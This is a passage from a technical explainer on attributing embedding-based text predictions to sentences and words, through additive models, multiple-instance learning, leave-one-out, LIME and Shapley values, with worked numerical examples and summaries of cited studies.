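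Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, come closer to providing the missing baseline for sentences. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with digital assistants, each labelled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" is labelled with location, theatre name and genre. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of labels, which gave 90 average vectors. They then left out each average vector in turn, estimated a vector for each concept from the other 89, and predicted the omitted vector by adding up the vectors for its concepts.

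As a baseline, they shuffled the labels and repeated the procedure 100 times. The last two columns show how often the true vector was among the five closest to the prediction.

| Encoder | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

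The sums clearly contain information about unseen combinations, but they give the wrong answer more than 40% of the time. As with BERT in the previous test, the highest cosine comes with the highest baseline. An untrained BERT scored 0.988 with both real and shuffled labels.

Guo and colleagues' baseline suggests that MiniLM's last layer removes much of the shared part and leaves the additive structure mostly intact. They report that additivity drops sharply in that layer because the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78, but the baseline falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the two grows from 0.11 to 0.29. The share of predictions in the top five falls only from 62% to 59%.

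This experiment adds the vectors of labels rather than of pieces of text, and averaging over many sentences removes most of what is specific to each one. It shows that sentence embeddings have additive structure, but not how closely the vectors of a particular document's sentences add up to the document's vector.

Even where addition fails, the units' vectors may contain most of the information in the vector of the whole text. In *FreeChunker*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the vector of a passage of 2 to 32 sentences from the isolated vectors of its sentences. For the smallest of three encoders, the predictions for new texts mostly had cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true vectors. The errors varied more for the two larger encoders. The network has 330 million weights and combines the sentence vectors through attention, so it provides no simple weights for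 attribution. Zhang and colleagues don't report a baseline with unrelated sentences, so some of the agreement may again come from the shared part.

### Why a good fit can miss the score

An approximation that reproduces most of a document vector can still be useless for explaining a prediction. Suppose the document vector is z = (1, 0.3), the approximation is (1, 0), and the head has weights w = (0, 1) and no constant. The approximation keeps about 92% of the squared length of z (1 out of 1.09). But the head uses only the second coordinate, so the true score is 0.3 and the approximate score is 0, and the explanation accounts for none of the prediction.

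Conversely, the approximation (0, 0.3) keeps only 8% of the squared length but gives exactly the right score. An error changes the score only if part of it lies in a direction that the head uses.

Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for this effect on similarity scores. For vectors of length one, let s be the cosine between a query and the true passage vector, and ρ the cosine between the true vector and its approximation. The query's similarity to the approximation is then

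sρ + r √(1 − s²) √(1 − ρ²)

where r is a number between −1 and 1. It measures how far the approximation error points in the same direction as the part of the query at right angles to the true vector. For a true similarity of s = 0.5 and a fit of ρ = 0.94, as in the regressions of Lee and colleagues, the approximate similarity could be anything from 0.17 to 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues consider large errors very unlikely because they assume the error points in a random direction relative to the query. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With 768 coordinates, r stays between −0.1 and 0.1 with at least 95% probability, which would keep the approximate similarity between about 0.44 and 0.50.

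This assumption may be reasonable for arbitrary search queries, but it is doubtful for a trained head. Training sets w so that documents with different labels get different scores. The part that all document vectors share adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot separate documents with different labels. If an approximation fits well mainly because it reproduces the shared part, its errors lie in the directions that distinguish documents, which are the ones the head uses. In the example above, the first coordinate could be the shared part. Documents with the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) would then get opposite predictions from the head but the same approximation, (1, 0).

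An analyst should therefore test the scores as well as the vectors. One way is to set the weights by a fixed rule, such as each sentence's share of the tokens, compute the sum of αᵢ(w·eᵢ) for many documents, and measure how much of the variation in w·z between documents this sum accounts for. The analyst can then compare the result with that of a sum over sentences from other documents. None of the studies above reports this comparison.

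Passing the test would still not show how to divide the score between similar sentences. If two sentences have nearly identical vectors, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with almost no change in the fit or the total score, as it can with correlated coordinates.

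## Models whose unit scores add up to the prediction

With an ordinary encoder, a document's score may not equal the sum of its units' scores, but developers can build a model in which it does. Such a model scores each unit separately and combines the scores by a fixed or learned rule. It computes the attributions as part of making its prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

### Averaged word vectors and a logistic head

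The citation model of Dvořáčková and colleagues, which applies a logistic head to averages of fixed word vectors, is the simplest case. For an abstract of N words with vectors e₁ to e_N,

logit = b + w·z = b + w·(e₁ + … + e_N)/N = [(b + w·e₁) + … + (b + w·e_N)] / N

The last step works because the average of N copies of b is b. Each term in round brackets is the logit the head would give an abstract consisting of that word alone, so the document's logit is the average of its words' logits. Dvořáčková and colleagues call their word scores SMER, for Self-model Rated Entities.

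Suppose b = 0.5 and w = (2, −1), and a text has three units with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The unit logits are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, which average 1.17. The average vector is (0.67, 0.67), and its logit is 0.5 + 1.33 − 0.67, which is also 1.17.

The equality does not hold for probabilities. The three units have probabilities of 0.92, 0.38 and 0.82, which average 0.71, but a logit of 1.17 corresponds to a probability of 0.76. Ranking the units by probability still gives the same order as ranking them by logit, because a higher logit always means a higher probability.

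A positive unit logit doesn't mean that the document would score lower without the unit. If λᵢ is the unit's logit and λ the document's, removing the unit lowers the document's logit by

(λᵢ − λ) / (N − 1)

In the example, removing the third unit lowers the document's logit from 1.17 to 1.00. If the unit's logit had been below the average of the other two, removing it would have raised the document's logit, even if the unit's logit was positive.

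### Predicting citations from word scores

Dvořáčková and colleagues used Word2Vec to learn vectors of 100 numbers. They counted a paper as highly cited if its citations in a given year exceeded the median, and tested the models only on the 5% most cited and 5% least cited papers in each test set. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random highly cited paper above a random paper from the other group, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

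| Test papers | Word counts | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of 2016–2017 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random fifth of 2017–2018 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random fifth of 2018–2019 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Random fifth of 2019–2020 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| All of 2018, after training on 2016–2017 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| All of 2019, after training on 2017–2018 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| All of 2020, after training on 2018–2019 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
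| Random fifth of 2020, cited in 2021 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Both models failed on the papers from 2020, probably because the pandemic changed what researchers cited. Otherwise, averaged vectors did about as well as word counts or better. Word counts reached 0.93 to 0.98 when the test set included the training papers, but this mostly reflects memorisation. The study didn't test a contextual encoder, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost by using an additive model.

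In a later run, Dvořáčková and colleagues trained the head on 6,964 papers from 2019 and 2020 and the word vectors on abstracts up to 2022. They then scored words that first appeared in 2021 or later, which were missing from the head's training data. "Omicron" scored 0.998 and the antibody drug "imdevimab" 0.997, while the vaccine "covishield" scored 0.615. These figures are probabilities for one-word abstracts, so they can overstate how much a word affects the prediction for a full abstract. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a logit of 6.2, which contributes only about 0.04 to the logit of a 150-word abstract.

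To check the word scores against real citations, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring words. For each word, they computed the share of papers containing it that later became highly cited. SMER scores correlated more strongly with this share than bag-of-words coefficients did. However, a bag-of-words coefficient estimates a word's effect with the other words held constant, so it doesn't have to match the share. The test also measures whether the words are associated with citations, not whether the scores explain the model.

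Another test deleted up to ten words from the abstracts, in order of their importance across the whole collection, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. SMER's ranking scored 0.50, where higher is better. Rankings from LIME and SHAP, two general methods that estimate word scores by altering the text, scored 0.48 and 0.33, and a random order scored about zero.

SMER was almost certain to do best in this test because the model's logit is an average of word logits. For any one abstract, deleting the words with the highest logits lowers the result more than deleting any other set of the same size. The outcome was uncertain only because the test used one list for all abstracts, and a high-scoring word has no effect on abstracts that don't contain it. The comparison is more informative about the rival methods, because the correct word scores are known. The averaged LIME scores did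 nearly as well as the exact ones. The SHAP ranking used the absolute size of each contribution, which mixes words that raise the prediction with words that lower it, and this may partly explain its lower score.

### Three changes that break the decomposition

The proof requires an average of fixed vectors and a linear head. Many encoders, including EmbeddingGemma 2, also divide the average vector m by its length |m|. The logit becomes

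b + (w·e₁ + … + w·e_N) / (N|m|)

This is still a sum with one term per unit, but |m| depends on all the units. In the example, replacing the second unit's vector (0, 1) with (0, −1) raises the first unit's term from 0.71 to 1.00. The logits from scoring each unit alone also no longer average to the document's logit. If the encoder scales the three unit vectors to length one as well, their logits average 1.07, while the document's logit is 1.21.

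A nonlinear head breaks the equality more seriously. For example, a head that outputs the smaller of two coordinates gives 0 to each of the units (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.5 to their average, (0.5, 0.5). That score comes entirely from combining the units, so no average of their separate scores can reproduce it. Unit scores from a nonlinear model are therefore not guaranteed to average to its prediction, but Dvořáčková and colleagues suggest that scoring words one at a time could still help analysts explore such a model.

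With contextual vectors, mean pooling and a linear head, the terms still add up exactly to the prediction, but each term depends on the surrounding words as well as its own. Suppose that in "The drug did not work" the term for "not" is 0.1 and the term for "work" is −0.9. The negation may have lowered the score mainly by changing the vector for "work" through attention. A reader who sees only the terms would conclude that the word "work" counted against the drug.

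Dvořáčková and colleagues propose two adaptations for contextual encoders. The first gives each word a fixed vector, the average of its contextual vectors over all its occurrences in the training texts. This preserves the guarantee but again discards the context. The second trains the head on ordinary contextual averages and scores each word as a one-word document, which loses the guarantee.

A compromise is to allow context only within short phrases. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) describes Aug-GAM, which uses a language model to turn each n-gram (a sequence of one or more consecutive words) into a vector separately. It adds up the vectors and fits a linear model to the sum. "Not good" can have a different score from "not" and "good", and the contributions still add up exactly. After training, a table with one number per n-gram can replace the language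 model. Because Aug-GAM adds the vectors instead of averaging them, a phrase contributes the same amount however long the text is.

### Scoring sentences separately

The proof also holds for units other than words, such as sentences. An analyst can encode each sentence separately, average the vectors and train a linear head on the averages. The document's logit is then the average of its sentences' logits, and each sentence's logit can reflect that sentence's grammar and word order.

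Meehan, Mrini and Chaudhuri (2022) use such averages as document vectors in *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings*. Their aim is privacy, but they also report that the averages keep a good deal of document-specific information and are useful for classifying sentiment and topic. The model is a bag of sentences, since shuffling a text's sentences doesn't change its vector.

Other rules for combining the scores suit other tasks. If the sentence logits are 2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, the average is 1.17 and the maximum is 2.5. The maximum makes sense when one passage can settle the label, such as a single violent scene that is enough for a content warning. One sentence then accounts for the whole score, and deleting any other sentence leaves the score unchanged. A weighted average with learned weights lets the model give a greeting less influence than a verdict.

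### Learning sentence scores from document labels

Documents often come with labels, such as the stars on a review, but labelling their sentences takes a lot of work. Multiple-instance learning trains a model to score the parts when only the whole has a label. A document is called a bag, and its sentences are called instances. The original rule was that a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) gives the example of a microscope slide, which shows cancer if any patch of it does.

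Reviews need a softer rule, because a good review can contain a complaint. A model by Kotzias and colleagues from 2015 averages the sentence predictions and is trained to give similar sentences similar labels. Angelidis and Lapata (2017), in *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the plain average with learned weights. Their model, MILNET, encodes each segment alone, predicts a probability pᵢ for every star rating, and combines the predictions:

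p = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₙpₙ

The weights aᵢ are positive and sum to one. Here it is correct to average probabilities, because the model defines its prediction that way.

Angelidis and Lapata collected about 335,000 Yelp reviews and 348,000 film reviews with ratings, and trained MILNET on 80% of each collection. To test the segment predictions, they had annotators label the sentences and clauses of about 200 reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The main comparison model, HierNet, uses the same kind of weights as MILNET to combine segment vectors, then classifies the combined vector. Because HierNet doesn't predict sentiment for each segment, they multiplied the document's predicted sentiment by each segment's weight. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

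| Method | Yelp, sentences | Yelp, clauses | Films, sentences | Films, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HierNet, with weights | 56.6 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| MILNET, without weights | 61.4 | 59.6 | 60.0 | 57.7 |
| MILNET, with weights | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| Sentiment dictionary with grammar rules | 56.5 | 58.2 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Network trained on labelled segments | 56.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

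MILNET was trained without segment labels, yet it outperformed the network trained with them on sentences and nearly matched it on Yelp clauses. However, the supervised network had only one or two thousand labelled segments to train on. In one restaurant review, HierNet's unweighted score was +0.26 for every clause, including "but nothing wowed me", for which MILNET's was −0.07.

The learned weights may account for only a small part of MILNET's advantage over plain averaging. On a separate set of labelled sentences, the model of Kotzias and colleagues was 86% accurate for both Yelp and films, while MILNET was 94% accurate for Yelp and 92% for films. When Angelidis and Lapata gave the Kotzias model MILNET's sentence vectors, its accuracy rose to 93% for Yelp and 91% for films.

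Angelidis and Lapata also asked people to compare short summaries made from the highest-scoring segments. Readers found summaries made of clauses more informative than summaries made of sentences, by 55% to 36%, but found the sentence summaries more coherent, by 70% to 24%. A single score for a sentence such as "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant" would blend two opposite judgements.

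Recent work has changed both the units and the rule for combining their scores. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) describes a system whose units are written by a language model, so its scores refer to generated text. MIL-BERT uses overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens. A linear layer gives each excerpt one score per class, and for most tasks the highest score for a class becomes the document's logit for that class. To save memory, the model first scans all the excerpts to find the highest-scoring ones, then computes the training update from those alone. Cadigan and colleagues applied MIL-BERT to collections of tweets with up to 882,000 tokens.

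### When attention weights are not attributions

The learned weights in such models are usually called attention weights. They show how much each unit counts, but not whether it raises or lowers the prediction, so they don't fully explain the prediction. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which proposed pooling instance vectors with learned weights, describes the weights as insight into each instance's contribution.

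*CAR-MIL* (2026) works out the case of a linear head. If sⱼ is the logit of unit j alone, the document's logit is μ = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, so the contribution of unit j is aⱼsⱼ. The weights come from attention scores uⱼ, which a softmax turns into positive numbers that sum to one. Raising one score takes weight away from the other units, so the effect on the document's logit is

∂μ/∂uⱼ = aⱼ(sⱼ − μ)

The table applies both formulas to the three units from before, with made-up weights. The document's logit is 1.3.

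| Unit logit | Attention weight | Contribution | Effect of more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

Only the contributions are additive attributions. The first two units have the same weight but contributions of opposite sign. The third has the largest weight and contribution, but giving it more attention would change the logit least, because its own logit is close to the average.

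The same problem appears in tests on images. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) uses bags of handwritten digits in which a 9 is evidence for one class and against another. The attention weights mark the 9s as important but don't show which class they support. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (2023) likewise notes that attention weights measure general importance across all classes. To fix this, it has the model make a prediction for each instance and multiplies that prediction by the instance's attention weight, as MILNET does.

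A nonlinear head requires a further change. Pooling the vectors first gives a score of ψ(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ), where ψ is the head and xᵢ the vector of unit i, and this has no unique split. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) describes an additive alternative, which applies the head to each weighted unit and then adds the results:

ψ(a₁x₁) + … + ψ(aₙxₙ)

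Each term is now that unit's contribution, whatever the shape of ψ.

A segment's contribution can be exact and still depend on the other segments. MILNET computes its weights with a recurrent network that processes all the segments in order. If a neighbouring segment changes, a segment's prediction pᵢ stays the same, but its weight aᵢ can change, which can change its contribution.

### Hierarchical classifiers and sentence prototypes

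Hierarchical classifiers build sentence vectors from words and a document vector from sentences. They often display a label for each sentence, but such labels don't necessarily add up to the prediction. Yan, Gui and He (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, present one called HINT. It encodes each sentence alone as sᵢ and estimates which topics the sentence covers. A graph step then mixes sentences on similar topics:

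s′ᵢ = ReLU(q_{i1}Ws₁ + … + q_{in}Wsₙ)

where W is a learned matrix and the weights q grow with topic similarity. HINT averages the mixed vectors s′ᵢ and classifies the average. For the explanation, it applies the same classification layer to the unmixed vector sᵢ. The sentence labels therefore describe vectors from before a nonlinear step, while the prediction depends on vectors from after it. Using s′ᵢ would make the sentence logits average exactly to the document's, if the last layer is linear, but each would then include information from other sentences.

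Three evaluators rated HINT's explanations of 100 predictions at 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.06 and 3.92 for two other methods. The evaluators could not observe the model's computation, so their ratings measure only whether an explanation seems to fit the predicted label. The evaluators also agreed only modestly with each other.

HINT was more accurate than a BERT classifier on all three datasets, with 89.1% against 87.6% on film reviews and 95.4% against 94.3% on Guardian news articles. Removing the graph step lowered HINT's accuracy by only about 0.1 points on the two review datasets and 0.5 on the news articles. If the remaining model simply averages separately encoded sentences and applies a linear layer, it meets the proof's conditions exactly. An additive model would then have been at most half a point less accurate than HINT on these tasks.

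Prototypes give a reason for each sentence's score. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) describes ProtoSurE, which compares every sentence with 10 to 100 learned prototype vectors and shows each prototype as the training sentence most similar to it. A linear layer turns the similarities into a score for the sentence, and the sentence scores add up to the document's score. In the paper's illustration, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype whose weight is 0.95, so it contributes 0.87 to a positive prediction. Sentences about service and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45, for a total of 2.02.

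ProtoSurE's unit scores add up exactly to its own prediction, but ProtoSurE is a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the answers of a large language model. It gave the same label as the language model on about 90% of texts on average. For the other texts, it explains a prediction that the language model did not make. Even when the labels match, the two models may have reached them in different ways.

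### What additivity costs

A model that scores sentences in isolation and then averages the scores cannot predict some labels correctly. Suppose the task is to detect reviews that contradict themselves, and sentence A is "The room was quiet" and sentence B is "The room was noisy". A review that only repeats A should get a negative logit, as should one that only repeats B, so both sentence logits must be negative. A review with both A and B should get a positive logit, but any weighted average of two negative numbers is negative, even with learned attention weights, and so is their maximum. The model needs sentence scores that depend on the other sentences, or a nonlinear step after combining the scores.

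Less extreme cases are common. An additive model will give the wrong score to a sentence such as "In patients it did not" unless someone rewrites it or joins it to the previous sentence.

MIL-BERT treated each author's tweets as one bag. It had a higher F1 score than the best earlier system for predicting an author's gender (0.78, up from 0.73) and occupation (0.55, up from 0.52). For how famous the author was, it scored only 0.43, against 0.55 for the earlier system, which used word counts. Cadigan and colleagues suspect that a single excerpt can reveal gender or occupation (one that mentions "my husband", for example), while signs of fame are spread over many tweets.

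MIL-BERT also did worse than an ordinary BERT classifier at assigning subject labels to European laws, scoring 69.2 out of 100 against 73.1. The cause is less clear in this case, because with 4,271 possible labels, memory limits forced the researchers to use excerpts of only 64 tokens.

Sentence scores can also be unreliable when the head was trained only on document averages. An average of 25 unrelated sentence vectors has about a fifth of the spread of single sentence vectors, so the head has to extrapolate when it scores one sentence, and its sentence logits can be extreme. They still average to the document logit, but the probability for a single sentence may mean little.

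Document labels also don't fully determine how the score is split between sentences, much as they don't fully determine a head's weights when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the sentences "We registered the trial in advance" and "The trial ran at twelve hospitals" appear only in highly cited abstracts, and always together. The head could give the first a logit of 3 and the second a logit of 1, or the reverse, and fit the labels equally well.

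Two tests of MIL-BERT show that success on whole documents doesn't guarantee good scores for their parts. In one, the model was trained only on labels for whole stories, yet it detected violence, racism and similar content in single passages with an average accuracy of 71%, about the same as classifiers trained on labelled passages. In the other, a version trained on the political leaning of news outlets classified outlets with an F1 of 0.87 but single articles with an F1 of only 0.39. Guessing among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. A story needs a warning because of particular passages, so its label is closely tied to the labels of those passages. An outlet's leaning is less closely tied to that of each article, since even a left-leaning newspaper prints articles with no political content, such as football results.

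## Scoring units by removing them from the text

An additive model provides exact unit scores, but only for its own predictions. To explain a prediction from an encoder that processes the whole document at once, an analyst can remove units from the text, encode the rest, and see how the score changes. This method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works even with an online service that returns just the document vector.

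An analyst also needs to encode the altered texts only once. With a linear head, each text's score is b + w·z, where z is its embedding, so an analyst who stores the embeddings can explain a second head, or the similarity to a new query, by computing new dot products.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one unit at a time. Let N be the set of all M units in a document, and f(S) the score of a text that keeps only the units in the set S. The attribution of unit i is

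f(N) − f(N without i)

Scoring units by removal takes M + 1 encodings, one for the full text and one for each shortened text. It shows how the score would change if the author deleted a given sentence and nothing else.

Suppose an abstract consists of three sentences:

- A: "The vaccine halved the death rate."
- B: "Deaths fell by 50% among the vaccinated."
- C: "The trial ran at twelve hospitals."

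An empty text has a logit of 0. The logit rises by 1 if the text reports the fall in deaths at least once, and by 0.2 if it mentions the hospitals.

| Sentences kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.2. The zeros correctly indicate that the author could cut either A or B alone without lowering the logit. They don't mean that the author could cut both, which would lower the logit from 1.2 to 0.2.

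### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind, removes several units at once. It draws random subsets of a document's words, computes the model's prediction for each shortened text, and fits a linear model to the results:

g(S) = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over all units i in S

The coefficients βᵢ are the attributions. The fit minimises a weighted sum of the squared differences between f(S) and g(S). Each weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the shortened text and the original, and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. LIME uses the lasso to select a limited number of words, which keeps explanations short. The same procedure works with sentences.

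LIME finds the additive rule that best describes the model's behaviour near the document, and the result depends on what counts as near. In the example, a regression on all eight texts with equal weights gives the three sentences scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If the random texts keep each sentence 90% of the time, A and B get only 0.1 each, because B is usually there when A is missing. A regression on only the full text and the three texts that lack one sentence reproduces the leave-one-out scores.

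The scores don't necessarily add up to the prediction either. The equally weighted regression has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 1.45 for the full text instead of 1.2. Ribeiro and colleagues note that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the document. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and reporting it with the explanation.

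The analyst chooses how many encodings to run. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, 5,000 samples took under three seconds with a collection of decision trees, but they would take far longer with a large encoder. In another of their examples, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

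### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine restoring the units to an empty text in a random order, each in its original place, and recording how much the score changes when unit i returns. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula

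φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks unit i, and |S| is the number of units in S. For sentence A in the example, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}. A adds 1 to the empty set and to {C}, and nothing if B is already there, so its value is 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. B also gets 0.5, and C gets 0.2.

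These values sum to 1.2, the difference in prediction between the full text and the empty one. They correctly show that the prediction depends mostly on the fall in deaths and that A and B support it equally. However, deleting only A would not change the prediction, even though A's value is 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet a requirement they call consistency. If a model changes so that a unit adds at least as much to the prediction as before, whichever other units are present, that unit's attribution must not fall.

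With a linear head, an analyst can apply the formula to the document vectors themselves. This gives each unit a vector Φᵢ, and

z = z₀ + Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_M

holds exactly, where z₀ is the vector of the empty text. A weighted sum of isolated vectors usually only approximates z. The price of exactness is that Φᵢ describes a unit's role in one document and can differ in another.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of the M units, which takes 2^M encodings. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP is a family of methods for approximating these values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, fits a LIME-style regression, weighted so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when all subsets are included. It can approximate the values with fewer encodings by using a sample of subsets.

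SHAP also treats a missing feature differently. It averages the prediction over the values the feature might have had, given the other features, instead of deleting it. Computing that average is hard, so implementations often treat features as independent or insert a fixed baseline value. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls the independence assumption unrealistic for documents retrieved for the same query, because their contents tend to overlap. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which defends the fixed-baseline version for financial text, lists the computation required as a notable limitation.

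| Method | Question it answers | Encodings for M units | For 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | What happens if only this unit goes? | M + 1 | 41 |
| LIME | Which additive rule fits best near this text? | a chosen sample | for example, 5,000 |
| Shapley, 50 random orders | What does the unit add on average? | about 50 × M | about 2,000 |
| Shapley, exact | the same | 2 to the power M | about 1.1 trillion |

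Sampling random orders makes Shapley values practical to compute, but the estimates are noisy. In the example, A adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so an average over 50 orders has a standard error of 0.07. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound that holds for any scoring function. For ten sentences, scores between 0 and 1, and 50 orders, the bound guarantees only that every sentence's error is below about 0.49 with 95% probability. Guaranteeing errors below 0.05 would take about 4,800 orders.

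Chen and colleagues used Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep before passing a text to a language model. They found that leave-one-out could be faster and more effective on their benchmarks, because it has no sampling noise. In a constructed example with repeated evidence, though, leave-one-out scored the duplicated sentences far too low.

Finding a few words that are enough to preserve a prediction requires another method. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared LIME with random search, which tries random subsets of the words and keeps the best one. With equal computing budgets, random search found better subsets in nine of ten comparisons.

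### Repeated facts in real documents

Sentences like A and B are common in long documents, which often repeat their findings in summaries and captions. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that for 19.5% of 154 questions about long PDFs, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere other than the annotated location. In a larger sample that included these questions, the share was 54% for financial reports.

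The researchers then tested four language models on questions whose facts appeared more than once in the input, using only the 25 to 32 questions per model that the model had answered correctly. When they masked the annotated location, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with only 20–53% when they masked every copy. For 41–56% of the answers, masking one location therefore wrongly suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

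Yuan and colleagues also tried ContextCite, which fits a sparse linear model to randomly shortened inputs, much as LIME does. When a fact had copies, its annotated location got about a third of the score it would have got without them. All the copies together got about as much as a single location without copies, which resembles the split between A and B.

Removing all copies together avoids the problem if the analyst can find them. An automatic detector closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every known copy, although it found only about half of the pages with copies. For document embeddings, an analyst could find sentences with similar vectors and remove them as a group, but some would share a topic without stating the same fact.

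None of these tests shows which copy the model used. If A and B are each enough to produce the prediction, the scores are the same whether the model relied on A, on B or on both.

### When one sentence negates another

Now suppose D is "The drug halved the death rate" and E is "The researchers have since withdrawn this finding." D alone scores 1, while E alone, D and E together, and the empty text each score 0.

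| Method | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Leave-one-out correctly predicts that deleting E would raise the score by 1 and that deleting D would change nothing. The Shapley values also show that D supports a high score and E cancels that support, which leave-one-out misses. But a reader could take E's value of −0.5 to mean that E by itself is evidence against a high score, when E has no effect without D.

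An interaction score measures what two units do together beyond their separate effects:

f(D and E) − f(D) − f(E) + f(neither) = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1

The interaction between A and B is also −1 (1 − 1 − 1 + 0). Readers therefore can't tell a repetition from a retraction by this number alone, so reporting the scores of all four texts is clearer. Testing every pair in a 40-sentence document takes 780 encodings beyond those for leave-one-out. If an analyst already knows that two sentences belong together, treating them as one unit takes fewer encodings.

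### Texts unlike those the encoder was trained on

The main objection to removal methods is that a text with parts missing may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data. For example, "The drug not cause damage" is ungrammatical. If the encoder gives it an unusual vector, the change in score may be partly due to the broken grammar rather than the missing word.

In an early test, described in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) removed either one random sentence or the same number of randomly chosen words from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. They computed the Wasserstein distance between BERT's first-token vectors for the original and altered passages, which is the smallest average distance the vectors in one collection must move to turn it into the other. The distance was 8.6 after removing scattered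 words and 4.1 after removing sentences.

Both versions lost the same number of words, so the difference comes from which words were removed. But Rychener and colleagues don't give the distance between two samples of unaltered passages, so it is unclear how close 4.1 is to normal variation.

In a second, more direct experiment, the researchers removed either five words or one sentence from texts and trained classifiers to tell the altered texts from the originals by their vectors. They used four encoders and texts from Wikipedia, Amazon, the New York Times and Reddit. Removed sentences were always much harder to detect than removed words, and accuracy on them was usually close to the 50% expected from guessing. With RoBERTa's vectors, however, the classifiers still detected many of the missing sentences.

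Larger units also leave fewer combinations to test. The passages in a related dataset averaged 137.7 words but only 5.1 sentences, which gives about 3 × 10⁴¹ subsets of words and about 34 subsets of sentences. Rychener and colleagues took advantage of this difference in GUTEK, a method that removes as few sentences as possible at a time and fits an unweighted linear regression. They tested it on a classifier that judges whether a paragraph can answer a question. GUTEK scored 88.6 out of 100 for finding the sentence with the answer, using ten altered texts. LIME, with its word scores summed by sentence, scored 37.7 with ten altered texts and 58.0 with a hundred. Ten altered texts are far too few to estimate more than a hundred word scores, so the comparison mainly shows the advantage of sentences when computing time is limited.

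Removing a whole sentence leaves the remaining sentences grammatical but can change their meaning. In the passage about the mouse trial, deleting "The drug shrank most tumours" leaves the "It" in "It did not cause the liver damage that ended an earlier trial" with nothing to refer to. Leave-one-out attributes the whole change in the prediction to the deleted sentence, including any part caused by the unclear pronoun.

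The objection is more serious for some questions than for others. If an author wants to know how cutting a sentence would change the prediction, leave-one-out gives the correct answer, however odd the remaining text, because the model would process exactly that text. Hase and colleagues agree that the removal causes the change in the prediction. They object that readers expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, and no data taught the model how to treat such inputs.

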